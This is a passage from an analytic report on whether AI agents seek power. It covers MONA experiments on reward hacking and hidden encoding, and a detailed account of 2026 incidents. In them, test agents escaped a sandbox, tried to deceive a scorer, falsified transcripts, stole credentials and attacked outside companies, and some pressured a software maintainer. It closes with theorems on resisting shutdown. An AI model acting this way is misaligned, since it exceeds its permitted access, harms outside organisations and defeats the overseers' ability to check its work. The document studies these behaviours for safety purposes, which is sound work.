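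The main objection is that people may not keep the tasks bounded. A company with a hundred AI services still has to decide what to do with them, and it could save money by automating that decision too. Drexler replies that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. This seems too optimistic for businesses that lose customers whenever a rival decides faster. Drexler also acknowledges that AI services could make a dangerous agent easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to stop combined services from behaving like one.

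### Limiting knowledge of people: Kumar and Garrabrant

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant consider withholding knowledge from AI systems instead, and recommend more work on advanced AI that does not model human psychology or preferences. In this report's terms, such a system would have little more than local awareness, however much it knew about physics or engineering.

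One of their reasons is that a system's work is harder to check if the system can predict what reviewers will approve of. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and the design looks good to human reviewers. If the system has no model of people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the system can predict what reviewers approve of, it may have produced something that merely appeals to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. That student's score is a weaker measure of how well they know the subject than the score of a student who studied the material.

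They also worry about manipulation. A system with an accurate model of people needs only a small design change to use that model against them, so an ordinary programming error could do much more harm than it would in a system that knows nothing about human weaknesses.

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise the main objection, that a system without human models may be very hard to use. Most useful tasks involve people, and even a transit network is difficult to specify without describing passengers. Abstract puzzles can contain information about whoever designed them. Human oversight is also a problem, because people who correct a system's reasoning give it evidence about what they notice and prefer.

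The proposal is also a poor fit for language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in an artificially generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans. Such training might suit a system for designing materials or proving theorems, but it would be useless for running a business or negotiating a contract, the jobs that would give a misaligned system the most contact with sources of power.

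### Limiting foresight: the MONA experiments

The method MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") shortens the period over which training rewards a model, without limiting what the model knows. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the method against reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise total reward over a whole episode, so the system can be rewarded for an early action that sets up a trick several steps later. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be for the rest of the task. The overseer judges this without seeing the action's later results. The system can still learn to take steps towards a distant result, but only steps whose usefulness the overseer can recognise.

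In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then poor code that passed them. The MONA version scored lower during training but higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The model with ordinary training learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no comparable effect on the decision. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model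 with ordinary training for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. Its concealment evidently did not depend on a penalty from the monitor, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring from hidden behaviour that a model is aware of its overseers.

The last experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that optimised over a long enough period learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as the researchers intended.

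Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in their model of the training process, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by making a bad action look promising. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. When the researchers based approval on the simulated outcome of the loan decision instead of the overseer's own judgement, the hidden signals returned.

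These results are encouraging but small in scale. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for weeks.

The main objection is that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted system. To earn approval for a good first step in a long project, a model may have to work out how the whole project will go, and could learn to pursue distant outcomes as a result. Ngo has argued against relying on short-sighted training for similar reasons. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the training incentive for long-term schemes, and that a model might pursue them for other reasons.

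MONA also limits how well a system can perform. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have made it very hard to learn. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. Developers who want their systems to find strategies that no human would think of have a reason to reward results over longer periods, even though this also rewards long-term schemes that people would miss.

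## What AI agents have sought inside their own tasks

In 2026 OpenAI trained an internal research model to persist at hard problems and to work with other agents. That July, during a test of hacking skills, agents running mainly on this model escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords, internet access and control over other people's computers. They left long records of their reasoning, so investigators could compare what the agents obtained with what they understood about the world.

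*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the week from 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. This was far too much to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period.

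### Impossible tasks and an imagined check

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", and the instructions ruled out any other method. An automated scorer then checks whether the flag is correct. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give enough access to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers put the share at roughly 30–40%. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved.

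OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from the other agents, but they all installed software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task realised that others were using this server and left a message there asking for ideas. Agents looking for ways around their own tasks found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

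Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to work out the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. Another agent soon confirmed that it worked. Submitting such a flag would have earned a pass, but the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which an AI model would read each transcript to see how the agent had obtained its flag. They also believed that seeing the shortcut flag was enough to disqualify an agent, and they called agents that had seen it "poisoned". The agents spent most of the next five days trying to defeat the second check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

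### What the agents gathered

One agent with a large computing budget became the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Most of this work fell into three projects, none of which had fully succeeded by 13 July.

The first project was to replace impossible targets with altered versions that an agent could solve. Agents built many and stored them on the shared server, but Wijk and colleagues never saw the test system use one. In the second project, agents tried to learn how the scorer worked by leaving behind programs that would report to the board after the agents' runs had ended. One of these reports contained the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The third project was to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts,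 about 7%, show a command different from the one the agent ran. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small-scale tests, though better falsification would have been harder to spot. They found no agent that had managed to erase earlier evidence from its transcript.

The agents also gathered resources that would help with all three projects. They broke into an outside customer's rented cloud environment and used it to reach the internet more easily. They shared tools, files and login credentials, and by 13 July they had administrator credentials for the software server.

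Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. One agent could end its run early to help others learn about the scorer, but it had most of its budget left and hesitated. Others urged it on, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed that it was poisoned and had little to lose. The agent that had first suggested this kind of experiment estimated that its own trial had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its submission. It decided that the information was not worth the risk and removed the program it had prepared.

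### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents went to Hugging Face looking for information. An early member of the board had noticed a private dataset there, containing records of another AI model attempting similar tasks, and asked whether anyone had credentials. On 10 July an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make one of the company's servers disclose private files. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects to join in, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours.

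According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

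For 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list every motive that appeared in each agent's reasoning. An agent could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
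| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60% as seeking the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. The two motives are also hard to separate, because records of other attempts might show how the scorer behaves. Still, most of the agents were almost certainly thinking about their test. Two-thirds of them also sought infrastructure or credentials, which are classic instrumental goals.

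Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, but such refusals were rare.

### The agents of 19 July

Some of the access remained after the agents that had obtained it stopped running. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left on the software server. They used these to regain administrator access to the server, then gained administrator control of a cluster of connected computers that OpenAI used for research. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* stresses that the later agents had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

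OpenAI's timeline for that day begins at 12:03 UTC with an alert about unusual requests. Over the next few hours the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including keys for OpenAI's security tools, and took over part of the testing system. At 17:34 they captured the flag for one of the exercises. Staff began stopping the runs three minutes later.

Even with administrator control of a research cluster, the agents were still working on the exercise. This fits a narrow objective, but it doesn't rule out wider ones, since OpenAI published little about the agents' reasoning on that day and the independent investigation covered nothing after 13 July.

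### The scorer, the other agents and the people

The agents of 8–13 July had a detailed model of the scorer. They compared its published versions, formed competing hypotheses about how it worked, and designed experiments to decide between them. Their most important error was believing that the shortcut flag would fail. The group had no easy way to discover that it would pass, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

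The agents also modelled each other fairly well, and could evidently plan around what someone else knew, wanted or might object to. They reserved shared resources, announced risky plans and waited for objections. They reminded each other of promises and appealed to fairness. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some of them began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could verify who sent them.

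They seldom applied this ability to people. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of the task, or that there was nobody to tell, although the group had full access to the internet by then. Agents often planned ways around automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. When people at Hugging Face cut off access as a countermeasure, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

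There were exceptions. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. Another requested access to a dataset through the stolen account that looked most established, because that request seemed more likely to succeed. Restraint also explains part of the pattern. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset and put the idea to the board. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first complied. Both agents had thought about how a person might see the email.

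This resembles the credentials example, in which the agent concealed its actions only once it considered that someone might stop it. The Hugging Face agents expected the scorer to fail them and worked hard to deceive it. They rarely considered that a person might intervene, so they made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff.

### Whether the neglect of people would last

In *Ajeya Cotra*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said she was struck by how often the agents sought things because they would be generally useful, without a specific account of how they would help with cheating. For example, the agents worked on better internet access because it would make the whole group more capable. She sees strong signs of instrumental convergence in this. The timescale had also grown. Cotra says that typical cheating by AI agents a year earlier took minutes, and that the most ambitious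 cases METR had described since then took hours. The July projects ran for days, and she thinks the agents were willing to start some that might have taken weeks.

Cotra finds it most comforting that the agents in the incident neglected people, but warns that this is "very plausibly something context-specific". The same kinds of model write poetry and give relationship advice, so they know a lot about people. The agents also seem to have taken their projects from the ExploitGym paper. Cotra thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have started an equally ambitious effort to deceive humans, perhaps by reading staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed them. In her view, this would not obviously have been harder than what they did.

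This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it. OpenAI has locked the main model away, so researchers cannot rerun the test with a different paper. OpenAI's review of earlier training found that the models had sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders, but it found little sign that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. This suggests another explanation, that the agents brought a habit of thinking about graders with them from training. If so, changing one paper might have had less effect than Cotra expects. Neither explanation offers much lasting reassurance. A habit learned in training could change with the next model, particularly if developers used human reviewers more often and some cheating got past them.

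### Trained persistence as an explanation

OpenAI puts more weight on how it trained the model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. Training rewarded this result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the training. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate overall, but serious cases increased sharply.

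Impossible tasks seem to have had a large effect on agents' use of the board. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, counted here as impossible, made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. An agent that cannot solve its task presumably keeps going for longer, so the effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, but both fit a system that has learned not to give up.

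This behavior does not seem to require a hacking task. In May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it used the shared server to ask other agents for it. Cotra also thinks the impossibility of the tasks explains the behavior more than their subject does, although a hacking task made it natural to investigate the software server.

Instrumental convergence and trained persistence are compatible explanations, but they imply different behaviour. Agents that had mainly learned a habit of collecting access would collect it whether or not it helped, while agents that were planning should stop when it was no longer useful. The transcripts contain some of each. The main coordinator sent agents into Hugging Face's network to look for a link to the test's target programs. When they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack, though its transcript ends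 soon afterwards. The agent that cancelled its own experiment weighed the pros and cons. Many others joined whatever project was under way, with only a vague hope that something useful would come of it.

Cotra thinks both played a part, much as people have instincts as well as long-term plans. She argues that training could not have rewarded the whole plan directly, because the agents had not attacked Hugging Face during training. That is true of an attack on this scale, but on 13 May an agent in a training run had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. The July agents may have built a new plan largely from familiar steps.

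The instructions and software around a model also strongly affected its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. Attacks could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. A change this large suggests that the agents' pursuit of access depended on their setting and was not a fixed drive.

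### Local awareness with a long reach

The July agents' strategic awareness was close to the local end of the scale. Their actions reached several companies, but awareness depends on what an agent models, not on how far its actions extend. The agents mostly understood Hugging Face as a collection of machines, files and permissions, though they occasionally thought about reviewers and dataset owners. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they modelled the police, the press or a government, any of which might respond to an attack on a company.

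Their time horizon is harder to classify. Each agent had a limited budget and a task that ended when it submitted an answer, much like the software tester that needs its tests to pass by this evening. Yet agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments whose results only others would see, and the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more budget left. The group was therefore working towards results that would come after many of its members' runs had ended. It was still trying to pass a test, though, and its five-day project was much shorter than the archive agent's fifty-year objective.

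Short-lived agents can cause a long-term problem if each leaves something behind for the next. This happened on 19 July, when agents from another model used keys that earlier agents had stored. None of the agents needed a long-term goal to do this. Cotra expects that a somewhat more capable group would try to set up a rogue deployment, which could be a first step towards takeover.

The figures describe only agents that found the message board. Wijk and colleagues did not study the rest, which made up most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test. The 90% participation rate is a poor guide to what an average agent would do, because it comes from agents that had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating.

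### Shorter cases at other organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. TechSpot reports that the three incidents involved six runs and three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

The models were asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag. According to Anthropic, their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Because breaking in was the assignment, access was less clearly an instrumental goal for them than for OpenAI's agents. The incidents are more relevant to whether a model recognises that its target is real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*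 quotes Anthropic as saying that the behaviour it most wanted, recognising a real target and stopping unprompted, occurred only in the most recent case. A model that treats an organisation as part of a simulation has no reason to predict how its staff will react.

People were much more central to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026) explains in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer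 into approving the code.

To form that plan, the agents had to understand that the maintainer had the authority to approve changes and might be swayed if several people seemed to want the same thing. This is the same kind of understanding as organisation-level awareness, although the project was not the organisation running the agents. The plan also gives Cotra's warning some support, since the agents turned their attention to a person when that person stood between them and their goal. The support is limited because Anthropic's model took most of the actions, and OpenAI's research model might have behaved differently.

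The agents may also have understood the maintainer poorly. Willison quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not told them explicitly what they must not do online. Because of these permissive conditions, AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is not comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006.

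The Chinese company Alibaba reported an earlier case that did not involve a hacking test. Its researchers were training an agent called ROME to carry out tasks on a computer, and found that it had diverted some of their processors to mining cryptocurrency. They reported that it had not been instructed to do this.

| Agents | What they gained | Whom or what they modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8–13 July | Internet access, credentials, shared tools, control of outside servers | The scorer and other agents closely, people rarely |
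| OpenAI, 19 July | Administrator control of a research cluster, stored secrets | The testing system; little published about their reasoning |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Access to real organisations' systems | Targets that their instructions described as simulated |
| AISI, 19 actions | No known success | A project maintainer whom they tried to pressure |
| Alibaba's ROME | Processor time for mining | No reported model of people |

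ROME's cryptocurrency mining looks the most like a textbook instrumental goal, because money is useful for almost anything, but it is also the case with the least evidence of a plan. Cryptocurrency has value only because other people will accept it, yet a program can mine it without representing those people. Strategic awareness would have required some idea of what ROME could do with the money, and Alibaba did not report that ROME tried to spend any.

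## Why seeking some power does not yet mean seeking power over humanity

The July agents' search for credentials fits the idea that many different goals give an agent a reason to seek power. Arguments for catastrophe need a much stronger claim. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
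- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. Most people want some money, but few would commit a robbery for it, and very few want to rule the world. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power, but their proofs mostly concern whether agents would seek some power, not whether they would seek power over humanity.

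### A theorem about switching an agent off

The best-known proof is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and fixed probabilities that an action in one state leads to another. Each state has a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

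Turner and colleagues want to know what optimal agents do across many possible goals, so they let the rewards vary. They define the power an agent has in state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could earn starting from *s*, and the average runs over the possible sets of rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot change it. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step.

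Suppose an agent can either let an engineer switch it off permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it can work on project A or project B and switch between them at any time. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. A running agent can choose the project with the higher reward, so its power is the average of the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3. The agent therefore has more power if it keeps running.

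A symmetry argument shows that keeping running is also the best choice for most goals. There are six ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2 and 3 among "off", A and B. In two of them, "off" gets the 3, and a very patient agent should accept shutdown. In the other four, A or B gets the 3, and the agent should keep running. Swapping the rewards for "off" and A turns any distribution that favours shutdown into one that favours running, so every goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours running, and project B adds more goals that favour running. With 99 projects, only one distribution in a hundred would favour shutdown.

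Turner and colleagues prove similar results for a large class of environments. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to the game, although few of them resemble its real scoring.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the theorem covers most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and cautions against drawing conclusions about trained systems from results about optimal ones. Turner and colleagues similarly note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of random ones. They only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they have no formal account of when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

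### Power over a sandbox

The formula measures power only over the states in the model. An agent has the most power when it can move to any state in one step and stay there. If the model contains only a sandbox (an isolated environment for running tests), an agent with full control of the sandbox already has the highest possible score. The theorem may then give reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown and keep its files and processors available, but it gives no reason to expect it to seek control of a ministry's budget, because the model has no state in which the agent controls one.

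The real environment can also contain routes to power that the agent doesn't know about. Turner and colleagues discuss an environment where going left leads to two possible final states and going right leads to three. Two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The table gives the agent's power after each move, again with random rewards between 0 and 1.

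| What the agent knows | Power after going left | Power after going right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows everything has more power on the right, but an agent that has not found the rare actions can do more on the left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. Some choice of ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying one has the power to win. Similarly, there may be a route to political power that an agent with only local awareness cannot pick out.

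### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain how an agent already trying to disempower humanity could survive our attempts to stop it, but not why it would try. The theorem also defines power very broadly, so that an agent gains power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that values being switched off above everything else can therefore seek power by switching itself off.

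Another objection concerns how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the alternative is still projects A and B. If rewards are random, a very patient agent's favourite state is in Dreamland nine times out of eleven. The same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown now predicts that most such agents will choose Dreamland.

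If we believe this, the danger has an easy fix. If we don't, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are nearly the same and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will want from the number of states, and this applies to the original shutdown result too. I would call this the most damaging objection to the counting argument, except that Tarsney gives another argument for expecting agents to seek survival, which involves no counting.

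The count also treats every rearrangement of an agent's values as equally relevant. In Thorstad's later version of the critique, a person can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of rearranged values that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, designers choose how an agent is trained, and most rearrangements of its values may never have been likely. Turner and colleagues accept that designers aim for good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't be used to determine how hard this is, because it doesn't include a training process.

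Thorstad also finds it odd to assume that an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. An agent with global awareness would have to know a lot about people, probably including what they would object to. As evidence of moral understanding, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act. Many of the July agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. Their attack was very far from disempowering humanity, so it doesn't establish the third claim either.

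An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, does include humanity. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent can use up resources in one region to improve another. If the agent gives the human region a low weight, it takes that region's resources to use elsewhere. Thorstad points out that designers could give the region a high weight, and resources would then flow towards people. The model also assumes global awareness, because the agent already sees the human region as something it can use.

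### Random desires and the pursuit of power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow focuses on the step from the first claim to the second. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take a lot of time and probably fail. Whether an agent pursues power depends on how useful the power would be and on what pursuing it would require, the risks and the alternatives.

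Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to seize humanity's resources and the other is to continue calculating digits of π. The agent may care about how it spends its time as well as what it ends up with, so it might not want to interrupt its calculation.

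When there are more than two actions or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

- The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In an illustration with three actions, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its current desires than to change them.
- It is more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later.

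The second bias could lead an agent to resist retraining. The first might even discourage a takeover, since the result would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict. The third resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but a preference for more choices can conflict with survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

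Gallow also warns that one choice can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. The three biases therefore give little support to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

### The attraction of near-absolute power

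Tarsney defends more of the original idea. In this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the added options extend the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost every agent will choose that position and accept at least a small risk to get it.

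An agent that survives could do nothing, which would have roughly the same result as its destruction, but it also has other options. This supports survival as an instrumental goal without counting states, so Dreamland does not undermine the argument. However, Tarsney acknowledges that real choices are rarely this simple, because gaining some options usually means giving up others.

In such cases there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

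| The agent's goal | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (the other three are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Achieve one good outcome (the other three are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent chooses the first position, and a hard-to-please agent chooses the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer.

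Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do whatever any other position allowed, so its final goals would never give it a reason to prefer less power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence better predicts the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless seeking it would require giving up a lot or they already expect to do very well without it.

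Suppose, for illustration, that absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its prospects without an attempt are worth 0.3, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if they are worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict very little in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

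Tarsney's definition also leaves open whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. If everyone in a group accepts the first pizza topping anyone suggests, each person has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to be worrying, so the argument doesn't need to show that most agents would.

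### Representing large-scale power as an option

An agent chooses based on its own estimates. If it gives a takeover a 60% chance of success, it may attempt one even if the true chance is 1%, and if it has never represented a takeover, it has no estimate to compare with its other options. This is one reason it matters that Carlsmith limits the hypothesis about incentives for power to "suitably strategic" agents. To seek large-scale power, an agent must represent some position with that power as reachable and expect the position to help with its goal, but it doesn't need a concept of ruling humanity.

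An agent can also have near-absolute power on a very small scale. If it cares only about passing a test, full control of the scorer is close to absolute power over everything it wants. This may help explain why the scorer mattered so much to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and why the agents of 19 July continued their exercise after taking over a research cluster. Tarsney's most predictive result might apply to these agents within the test, yet be almost no evidence of whether they would seek power over a government.

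### Reaching large-scale power in small steps

An agent might end up with enormous power without ever having that outcome in mind. It could want slightly more computing power, then slightly more money, then slightly more influence. Yet the whole sequence can be very unlikely even if each step is likely, as an example from Gallow shows. Each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With 100 prizes and random desires, it has a 99% chance of waiting on the first day. But it is no more likely to want the last prize than any other, so it has only a 1% chance of waiting until the end.

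Turner and colleagues also warn that most goals may favour position B over position A, and most may favour C over B, but these need not be the same goals. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three lasting states and another to only two of those three. The first route leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of goals, because agents that want one of the two shared states can reach it more directly by the other route.

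The reply is much stronger if each step, like extra money, helps with everything and has no downside. By Tarsney's result, almost every agent would then take each step, and so would take all of them. The main question is how large the downsides are. If each step carries a 2% chance that people notice and reverse all the agent's gains, the agent has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps. A locally aware agent that sees no downside to each step might keep going where a better-informed one would stop, but it would probably be caught.

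An agent that gains power in small steps doesn't need to foresee the position it will end up in, but it still has to see why each step is worth taking. An agent with only a local model can recognise the value of another processor, but it has no reason to cultivate a relationship with a regulator unless that model connects the regulator's decisions to something the agent wants.

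## Whether local gains can grow into global power

The best argument that AI agents could gain global power without a global plan starts from compounding growth. An agent that doubles its resources at each step needs far fewer steps than one that makes a hundred small gains, so it has fewer chances to get caught. Suppose some agents take over a few machines because these would help with a task. They run copies of themselves on the machines, and the copies find passwords that give them access to more machines. Each step makes sense for local reasons, and none requires the agents to know anything about governments.

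Selection could help the agents gain power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once AI systems can copy themselves and adapt, copies that are better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the rest. The population could become stealthy without any copy understanding what it is hiding from, much as concealed cheating arises in Hochberg's model of training.

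People might also do much to turn an AI system's local gains into global power by giving AI more control. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes AI making up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to turn control over to it. Agents hidden on a bank's computers gain power whenever the bank moves more of its decisions onto those computers, even without seizing anything more. Sotala adds that an AI system that had gradually gained a great deal of power might then find a way to become far more powerful.

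Each part of this case can fail. People may find and remove the agents, defenders may learn faster than the copies adapt, and controlling a huge number of machines may not give the agents power over anything offline.

### Ten doublings

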